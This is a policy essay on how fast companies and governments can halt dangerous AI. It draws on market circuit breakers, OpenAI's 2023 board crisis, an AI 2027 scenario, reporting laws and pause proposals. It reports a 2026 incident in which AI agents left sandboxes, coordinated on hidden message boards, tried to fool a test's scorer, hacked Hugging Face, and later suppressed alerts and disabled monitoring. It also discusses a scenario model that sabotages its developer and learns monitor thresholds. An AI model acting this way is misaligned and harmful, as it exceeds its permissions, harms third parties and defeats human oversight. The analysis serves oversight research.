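All of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly. CME did not receive the stock market's automatic messages, so it had to halt its futures by hand. Its staff heard about the halt at once because the New York Stock Exchange had opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the index reached the limit. They still took about a minute to stop futures trading, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that time.

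The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from exchanges and large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own rules. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, reports that price swings and trading costs rose just after the market reopened. It also reports that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most, and concludes that overall they helped to stabilise the market.

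The halts did not end the decline, and on 16 March the index closed down 12%. Unlike the flash crash, this fall had a real cause, and governments and central banks needed days to respond to it.

A halt can also deepen a fall in prices if people rush to sell before it begins. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee cited evidence of this "magnet" effect in China, where selling had intensified as prices approached a 7% limit. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of it in March 2020. On 11 March, for example, the index fell no further than 6.07%. No American market has come close enough to the 20% limit, which ends trading for the day, to test for the effect there.

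### Whether an AI company could use the same kind of rule

These halts worked partly because the trigger was a number that a computer could check, one operator could stop trading, the halt applied to all competitors, and nobody lost much by waiting. An AI company is only loosely comparable to an exchange, and OpenBrain's position in September 2027 is a hard case for a similar halt because its evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous and a rival is two months behind.

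OpenBrain has no direct measure of whether Agent-4 is working against it, only unreliable probes and an emergency shutdown system with a vague trigger. The company could set a limit on something it can measure, such as the number of daily probe alarms or the amount of data leaving its servers. But exchanges have misjudged their triggers even though they can measure prices directly, and an indirect measure of disloyalty would probably be less reliable. Agent-4 could also learn the limit and stay below it.

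A fixed limit would also go out of date quickly. The 350-point trigger was outdated within months, and AI research in the scenario moves much faster than share prices rose in the 1990s. Exchanges now recalculate their limits every day, and the bands around individual shares follow recent prices. An AI company could likewise compare a model's current behaviour with its recent behaviour. This would catch an abrupt change but could miss a gradual one, just as a price band based on the last five minutes can miss a slow decline because the band moves down with the price.

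OpenBrain comes closer to meeting the second condition, since it can switch off its own data centres. But Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, whereas CME's traders do not run the computers that halt them. OpenBrain's leaders can also set aside a rule they made themselves, while an exchange needs the SEC's approval to change its halts and so cannot drop them whenever they are inconvenient.

The third condition is missing altogether, because DeepCent continues if OpenBrain stops. Market halts have had gaps too. In August 2015, investors could trade shares elsewhere while the New York exchange was still preparing to open them, and in March 2020 futures trading continued for the minute it took CME to act. These gaps were small because regulators could make every American exchange follow the same rule. The American government could halt all American AI companies, but it would need a treaty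 to include China.

A 15-minute halt would use up less than 0.02% of OpenBrain's two-month lead, but it would achieve little. In a market, a halt can solve the problem by itself because it gives buyers time to return. Agent-4, however, would be just as dangerous after 15 minutes as before, and in the slowdown ending the researchers need up to several weeks to find out what it has been doing.

An automatic halt could still give people time to meet. If a set number of alarms stopped Agent-4 for three days, OpenBrain would lose at most 5% of its lead, and Agent-4 would do no research while the committee gathered. Judging by the Cuban Missile Crisis, the committee might be able to meet within three days but need longer to reach a decision.

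The rule would therefore have to specify what happens if the committee has not decided by then. If Agent-4 restarted automatically, members who wanted to continue could get their way by prolonging the discussion. If it stayed off until it had passed a specified test, delay would favour the more cautious members. After August 2015, the exchanges took a step in this direction by no longer letting trading resume just because ten minutes had passed. But they already had a way to find a fair price for a share, whereas OpenBrain would need a test that Agent-4 could not cheat.

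## Two episodes at OpenAI, 2023 and 2026

An automatic halt gives people time to meet, but they still have to reach a decision and make it last. OpenAI has twice publicly struggled to do this. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. In July 2026 the company discovered that its AI agents had broken into another firm's computers. Enough dates are known in both cases to measure how long each step of the decision took.

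### The board dismisses Altman

*AI 2027* compares the relationship between OpenBrain's AIs and its human staff to that between the company and its board. In each case, a small group has the formal power to call a halt but gets most of its information from those it oversees. OpenAI's nonprofit board was in this position. Helen Toner, one of its directors, later said that the board learned about ChatGPT's 2022 release on Twitter.

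The board had six members in November 2023: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had thought about proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until directors friendly to Altman no longer held a majority. He wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo of complaints at their request. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that two executives told the directors in October that they did not trust Altman. The directors discussed this for several weeks and told very few people, because they expected Altman to fight back if he found out.

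The rest happened quickly:

| November 2023, San Francisco time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16, evening | The board tells Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she will be interim chief executive |
| Friday 17, noon | The directors dismiss Altman on a video call, and OpenAI announces within about half an hour that he was not "consistently candid" with the board; Brockman resigns later that day |
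| Sunday 19 | Talks about Altman's return fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch; around midnight, Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman a new research group |
| Monday 20 | More than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigns and Altman returns; Sutskever signs it too |
| Tuesday 21, late evening | OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only director to stay |

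### Why the dismissal did not last

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff gave them somewhere else to go. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. The directors did not give the staff a detailed explanation, though one might have won some of them over.

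President Kennedy used the nearly four days between choosing the blockade of Cuba and starting it to prepare his own side. OpenAI's directors announced their decision publicly less than a day after telling Murati. Secrecy had helped Kennedy's advisers, but it also kept OpenAI's decision from the people who would have to carry it out.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, 112 days after the dismissal, but did not publish the full review. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or hearing Altman's side, and they had not expected to destabilise the company.

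More preparation might have kept the decision from being reversed, but it would also have given Altman more time to organise against it. The directors' fear of a leak was reasonable, given how fast his supporters organised over a weekend. Meeting sooner would not have made the directors better prepared or reduced the risk of a leak.

WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore evidence about whether a board can enforce a decision, but it provides little evidence about how quickly a board would recognise a dangerous AI. In *AI 2027*, employees' protests likewise save OpenBrain's chief executive.

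### The agents' message board

The 2026 episode began with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating a computer. OpenAI was training and testing them in sealed environments. It meant most of them to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways to leave each other messages and to get online. During a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

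| 2026 | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message asking others for a missing file | 0 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the message board; they advise that the test need not stop | 46 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders open a security incident and take the affected system offline | 54 |
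| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 56 |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet and start a new message board | 57 |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60 to 62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible | 65 |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI, and responders begin to stop the tests | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face | 69 |
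| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 70 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last version it has found of the main model's family | 78 |

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two researchers from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research date the start of the agents' main message board to the evening of 8 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had wiped an earlier board when it rebuilt the system, without knowing the board's importance. Within a few hours of the first message on the new board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

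The investigators had no mandate to examine how OpenAI responded. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, lists the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes as outside the agreement. The dates when OpenAI's staff noticed things and made decisions therefore come almost entirely from OpenAI.

Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorts security signals. The company then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The attack had run over a weekend, and the company afterwards improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

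On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took another three days to find out that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, considers this delay among the main findings, because stopping a worse attack would require noticing it in near real time.

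### Earlier chances to stop

OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem three times before the break-in, which came more than six weeks after the first sighting in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the May sighting and to the alert of 27 June.

On 27 June the people on call traced the suspicious activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using a message board, but they still advised that the test could continue. The break-in happened two weeks later. A process as slow as Kennedy's, which took nine days, would have finished on 6 July, five days before the break-in.

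Stopping that one test would probably not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in new tests, which OpenAI launched on 8 July. To prevent the attack, somebody would have had to realise that agents in any test might do the same, and keep all such tests closed until the company had dealt with the problem.

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders took the system offline and removed the agents' access. But the response leaders did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. They treated the problem as an ordinary security fault, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July. The agents had internet access again within two days of the rebuilt system coming online.

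In both the 5 July decision and the board's 2023 decision, people with the authority to act did so promptly. Each decision failed within days because they had misjudged what it would take to enforce it.

### Where the time went

The table splits both cases into the five steps of decision time. The 2026 column starts with the agents' first message, and the alert of 19 July counts as the moment when the problem reached people who would stop it. The last column converts those delays into research time at OpenBrain's multiplier for September 2027.

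| Step | Board, 2023 | Agents, 2026 | 2026 delay at a multiplier of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sutskever has doubts by late 2022 | 14 days | 1.9 years |
| Report | About a year until the outside directors hear his full case | 54 days | 7.4 years |
| Convene | Part of several weeks of private talks | Part of the 5.5 hours below | |
| Decide | The rest of those weeks | 5.5 hours from the alert to the first stopped tests | 12 days |
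| Enforce | Under an hour, but undone in less than five days | 10 days until the last known version is off | 1.4 years |
| Total | More than a year, with no lasting result | 78 days | 10.7 years |

OpenAI's dates for the last steps differ slightly. The introduction to its technical report puts the first containment measures on 20 July, but according to the detailed list of events, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. The table uses the detailed list.

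Reporting took longest in both cases. In 2026 it took about 70% of the total time, while convening and deciding took 0.3%. The 2023 figure is less certain because it depends on Sutskever's memory of when his doubts began. He was also waiting for a favourable majority rather than for a chance to speak.

The 2026 delay divides differently if 27 June counts as a decision. Reporting would then take 32 days, the on-call staff would decide the same day, and their wrong decision would stand unreviewed for another 22 days, until an alert led someone to reverse it. Convening would still account for almost none of the delay.

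*AI 2027* makes reporting look easier than it was at OpenAI, since the evidence against Agent-4 reaches OpenBrain's leaders within the month. At OpenAI, the people who had the warning for most of the time did not recognise it as a matter for the leadership.

### Whether faster meetings would have helped

Faster meetings would have helped OpenAI only on the last day. Within three hours of the alert on 19 July, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored on the company's own systems. An immediate halt could have prevented that, but the attack on Hugging Face had already ended six days earlier.

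A slower decision on 27 June might have been better. The on-call staff decided within the day. If they had first met with alignment researchers, someone might have asked why agents in separate tests were communicating with each other. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

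The speed of AI research does not explain the failure either. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up for November 2026. At that rate, the 68 days from the first message to the first stopped tests were equivalent to about 116 days of research at the original pace. A danger one year away at the original pace would have left OpenAI 215 days to respond, about three times as long as it needed.

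The attack left much less time to respond because the agents did not have to wait for any new research. They took data from Hugging Face just over three days after regaining internet access. Once they could run commands on one of its machines, they gained control of several groups of its servers in less than 13 hours. As with the theft of Agent-2 in the scenario, the time available to respond depended on how fast the attackers could act.

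The same 78 days would be far more dangerous at OpenBrain's pace. They would fit within the race ending's window of 92 to 121 days, but could leave as little as two weeks. If the danger were one year of research away, the window would close after about a week, before anyone at OpenAI had noticed the message board.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI cut the planned decision time from weeks to about an hour. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitors that read the models' written reasoning and page staff when they detect dangerous behaviour. The goal is to send a notice within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

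This is close to a standing rule that the work stops if nobody can tell whether the alarm is real. On 27 June, uncertainty instead allowed the work to continue. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and is setting out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. At a research speed multiplier of 50, an hour contains about two days of research time, and 68 days contain more than nine years.

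OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have been ample time for a one-hour process. However, the company improved those monitors using lessons from this incident, so the estimate applies to a repeat of it and may be too optimistic about a new kind of incident. The hour also starts only when a monitor raises the alarm. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

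Larger decisions took longer. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, six days after the alert. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

OpenBrain's leaders refuse such a delay with a rival close behind. OpenAI agreed to one only after its agents had attacked another company and the public knew about it. The warnings in May and June had not led to a comparable pause.

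### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Some early criticism understated how much OpenAI had known. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August that OpenAI had detected the message board only after the attack. The company's technical report later showed that staff had seen it in May.

Others, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, objected that the outside investigation covered only a week of activity and that OpenAI could redact the findings. One compared it to the review of Altman's dismissal, which the commenter regarded as basically a cover-up. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. OpenAI also let them return twice after their first visit. For measuring decision time, the narrow scope matters more than OpenAI's power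 to redact, since no outsider has published a check of who knew what in May and June.

The first public account also contained mistakes. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release" and said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. A week later, it said it had never planned to release that model. In August, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. It was still useful that OpenAI told the public within a day of finding the link, because other companies could start checking their own systems while OpenAI worked out the details.

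State governments responded over the following months. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from those practices.

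*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The dates partly support this, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around their restrictions well before the break-in. But people who had seen agents exchange notes and reach the internet would not necessarily have predicted that hundreds of them would attack another company together.

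OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions, and said that OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, which supports Pusateri's claim about other labs.

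The reply does not explain why the warnings took so long to reach the right people. OpenAI has largely agreed with its critics on that question. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a shorter account published the same day it used "should" instead of "could".

The lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and any court order will come later. At a multiplier of 50, those 118 days would contain 16 years of research.

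## How quickly governments are told and can act

Laws in California and New York, and a code of practice in the European Union, set reporting deadlines for AI developers that range from 24 hours to several months. The deadlines for the most dangerous incidents are much shorter than the time California took to sue OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain's leaders decide by themselves to keep using Agent-4. The Oversight Committee, which includes government officials, votes on the question only after the memo leaks.

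### What developers must report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it does not cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are. A company that discovers a "critical safety incident" must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

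Most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Agent-4's sabotage would probably qualify once OpenBrain had proof of it. But in September 2027 OpenBrain has only circumstantial evidence, and its lawyers could argue that it has not yet discovered an incident.

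Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and reports in writing. This rule fits the scenario better than the incident deadlines because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally and would have to send summaries of its risk assessments even if nobody had proved that the model had done anything wrong.

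The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the three-month cycle for internal use are the same as California's. However, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any other schedule for internal use, so it could refuse a slower one.

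New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its deadlines do not yet bind anyone. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it closer to California's law and kept the 72-hour deadline. The maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (the earlier figures are from IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The law will have taken effect at least 18 months after the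 legislature first passed it, which is 75 years of research time at a multiplier of 50.

In Europe, the deadline for reporting an AI incident depends on the harm. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also update the safety report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will release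 a more capable model within a month.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* explains. The code is voluntary, so a developer can follow its timetable or show that it meets this duty in some other way.

These are the main deadlines, converted into research time:

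| Report | What starts the clock | Deadline | At a multiplier of 2 | At 10 | At 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: imminent danger to life | Discovery | 24 hours | 2 days | 10 days | 50 days |
| EU: critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's role | 2 days | 4 days | 20 days | 100 days |
| New York: other critical incidents | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | 6 days | 30 days | 150 days |
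| EU: serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's role | 5 days | 10 days | 50 days | 250 days |
| EU: death | Awareness of the model's role | 10 days | 20 days | 100 days | 1.4 years |
| California: other critical incidents | Discovery | 15 days | 30 days | 150 days | 2.1 years |
| EU: other serious harm | Awareness of the model's role | 15 days | 30 days | 150 days | 2.1 years |
| EU: update on an unresolved incident | The previous report | 4 weeks | 56 days | 280 days | 3.8 years |
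| EU: final report | Resolution of the incident | 60 days | 120 days | 1.6 years | 8.2 years |
| California and New York: risks from internal use | The calendar | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| EU: updated report on leading models | The calendar | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |

### Deadlines that start from an event or from the calendar

Periodic reports go out of date sooner when research is faster. A company that reports every three months sends four summaries a year however fast its research moves, so each summary has to cover more research as the multiplier rises. At a multiplier of 50, the company would have to send a summary about every 44 hours for each one to cover only what three months of research would produce at normal speed.

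In the scenario, OpenBrain could send a summary at the end of August 2027 that did not mention Agent-4, because the model did not yet exist. The next would be due at the end of November. By then OpenBrain would have built Agent-4 and come to suspect it, the Oversight Committee would have voted to keep using it, and Agent-5 would probably be in use. The window in the race ending closes 92 to 121 days after the first warning sign, so a three-month cycle guarantees only one summary in that time.

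Incident deadlines don't have this problem, since more incidents produce more reports. But they only start once somebody notices the incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, 69 days after the agents' first message. If the EU code applied to the models involved, its five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public. Even a one-hour deadline would have made little difference, because most of the delay came before OpenAI made the link.

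New York's wording could make the reporting period begin earlier. A company has 72 hours to report once it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, even if its leaders never decide that one has. This makes it harder to gain time by leaving an investigation unfinished. The wording might not have helped with OpenAI's early warnings, though. The staff who found the message board on 27 June knew that agents were using it, but it is doubtful that this alone met the definition of a critical safety incident.

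The difference between the two states' deadlines would matter in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project's later variation on *AI 2027*. In that scenario, researchers circulate their memo at the end of September 2027 and a whistleblower leaks it on 10 October. If the memo triggered both deadlines, New York would be notified by about 3 October, a week before the leak, but California might not be notified until the middle of the month, several days after the story reached the newspapers.

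Lawmakers could also tie reports to progress in the AI. The EU code partly does this by requiring a developer to update its safety report when a model's capabilities change materially. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change to customers. Other updates are due within "a reasonable amount of time". Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the next risk level, and describe how they expect to develop their current model over the following six months, including with the help of other AIs. These forecasts could give officials time to prepare before an incident happens. But the safety reports are for models on the market, and OpenBrain can use Agent-4 for research without ever putting it on the market.

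### What officials can do once they know

Reporting an incident on time completes only the second of the five steps in a decision. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 does not give it the power to stop a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report or breaks its own published safety framework. A company whose framework required it to stop using a model like Agent-4 would risk a fine for continuing, but the fine would be small compared with the value of staying ahead of a rival.

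New York's office has similar powers to review and share reports, and it can write further reporting rules without a new law. It could use this power to ask for more frequent summaries as research speeds up.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, get access to models and order recalls. A recall could remove a dangerous product from the European market, but it would be less useful against an AI that an American company was running in its own data centres.

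Officials also need staff who can understand the reports they receive. A report that arrives in two days saves little time if it then waits a month for a qualified reader. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the EU's AI Office had talented people but too few of them, and that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

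### Whether the state deadlines will survive

The federal government may still override the state rules. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. According to IAPP, an executive order of December 2025 tries to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, goes further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the bill would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. At a multiplier of 10, those three years would contain 30 years of research.

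As of early December 2026, the state laws remain in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC argues no president or agency can erase these laws and has contested every federal attempt to do so since the executive order. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

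A federal standard would not necessarily slow reporting. Both states let their agencies accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report when federal officials do, while California's law doesn't require that the state receive a copy.

### Amodei's case that lawmaking is too slow

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. He compared American politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He thought even the early steps policymakers were then taking were at least a year behind the technology.

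Amodei sees slow lawmaking as partly justified, because governments have grave powers they should usually use carefully, and because laws written early can aim at the wrong dangers. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real problem. He says Anthropic has run into this with its own safety policy, where 95% of the effort to meet a fixed list of requirements can go to things that matter very little. Anthropic therefore supported reporting laws first, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, to gather evidence for stricter rules later.

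Governments that follow the advice to do the slow work in advance may write a poor law because the danger is not yet clear, but if they wait until it is, the law may come too late. Amodei believes the evidence is now good enough to legislate. The hacking ability of Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that AI had become a matter of national security, and he wants Congress to regulate the most powerful models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

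Under Amodei's proposal, independent testers would examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks, and companies would have to report safety incidents promptly. Once in place, this system would be much quicker than writing a law for each new danger. But it would cover only the release of models, and the main danger in the scenario comes from Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses for its own research. To stop Agent-4, the government would need the same power over internal use.

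The proposal also depends on Congress, which Amodei thinks is too slow. He argues that clear evidence of risk, the first economic effects and a public backlash have opened a "window of opportunity" in which Congress might act much faster than usual. The Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared the same month, and Roll Call described it as one of a growing number of AI proposals in Congress. The growing number is evidence of interest, but each new proposal still has to get through the usual committees and votes.

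### The case that the government could order a slowdown now

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, is more optimistic about how fast the government could move. It mainly argues that the United States could already require AI companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". The post followed an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that over 1,300 people signed the letter and that they asked the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

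The quickest of the project's four options is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none to train or improve models. They could still earn money, and an inspector would only need to check what the computers were doing. The project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

The other options take more work. Companies could spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The government could also limit which models companies may use for AI research, for example by requiring them to be at least nine months old. The most ambitious option is a legal limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month. Independent assessors would estimate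 each company's risk. The project considers this the best design but the hardest to carry out well. The claim about little setup time therefore applies mainly to the pause.

Much less of the post deals with legal authority. The project assumes that the federal government would enforce the rules, and concedes that Congress may need to approve some of them, as well as a new agency with the power to compel audits. It names one existing law, the Defense Production Act, as a possible way to control the supply of computing power. The act lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In the slowdown ending, the President uses it to take computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors.

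### Doubts about the legal powers

A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's post that "There is no law that lets anyone do this." The reader argued that the Defense Production Act was designed to make factories produce more, and that the courts would be suspicious of a president who used it to make data centres produce less. The other obvious candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President powers over foreign commerce in a declared emergency. But the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law does not authorise tariffs, and the reader took the ruling as a warning against finding new powers in old statutes.

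Requiring companies to use their computing power for customers would be easier to defend legally than banning research, because it looks more like the allocation that the Defense Production Act allows. The government would still have to show that the order served national defence, and a court could suspend it while considering the case. The companies might obey in the meantime, as they may have their own reasons to want a pause that binds all their American competitors.

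The same reader estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. The reader gave 15 months for the Dodd–Frank financial reforms, but 22 months passed between the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 and the signing of that law in July 2010. An agency would then need another 12 to 24 months to draft a rule, collect comments and publish the final version. These steps add up to 20 to 46 months, so the reader's estimate allows a good deal of extra time for funding and staffing an agency. Even a 20-month process starting in August 2026 would last until April 2028. Some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect the automated coder before then, and all of them want an aggressive slowdown to have begun by the time it arrives.

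Another commenter pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress can also write a simple prohibition into the law itself, and agencies can skip the comment period when they have good cause. A temporary pause would suit this fast route better than a limit on risk, which would need trained assessors and an agreed method. However, Congress acted quickly in those cases because the emergency was already obvious, whereas in the scenario the evidence against Agent-4 is still ambiguous when the committee votes.

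The commenter also claimed that the executive branch had already given orders to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 without a clear legal basis, and would do so again if it believed an AI was uncontrollable. Another commenter argued that plans for AI safety should not depend on a president ignoring the constitution, and a third feared that a government with emergency control of AI would keep that control. A president who can halt research within a day can also use that power to favour one company, as happens in the slowdown ending.

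Amodei and the AI Futures Project are partly estimating different steps. Amodei's several years are mostly the time Congress needs to decide, while the AI Futures Project's short setup time covers enforcement after the government has decided. Both could be right, because a president who could impose a pause within days might still take years to want one. The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. That lead gives a president some room to act alone, but only if the decision comes before it has shrunk.

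Enforcement also requires access to the companies. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to work inside them with the same access as employees, and cites METR's work at Anthropic as an example. One commenter objected that this access is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it as soon as an audit threatened to delay training. Another suggested copying bank supervision, where examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced. Giving auditors the same right at AI companies would probably require an act of Congress, so lawmakers would have to start well before anyone needed to order a pause.

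## Anthropic's measured speed-up and waiting periods in 2026

In November 2026, METR's auditors at Anthropic estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. This estimate is the best public evidence of how fast AI research is now moving. Later that month, Anthropic announced a delay to its next large training run and a waiting period before it uses new models for some research. Most of its research continues during both.

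### What METR measured

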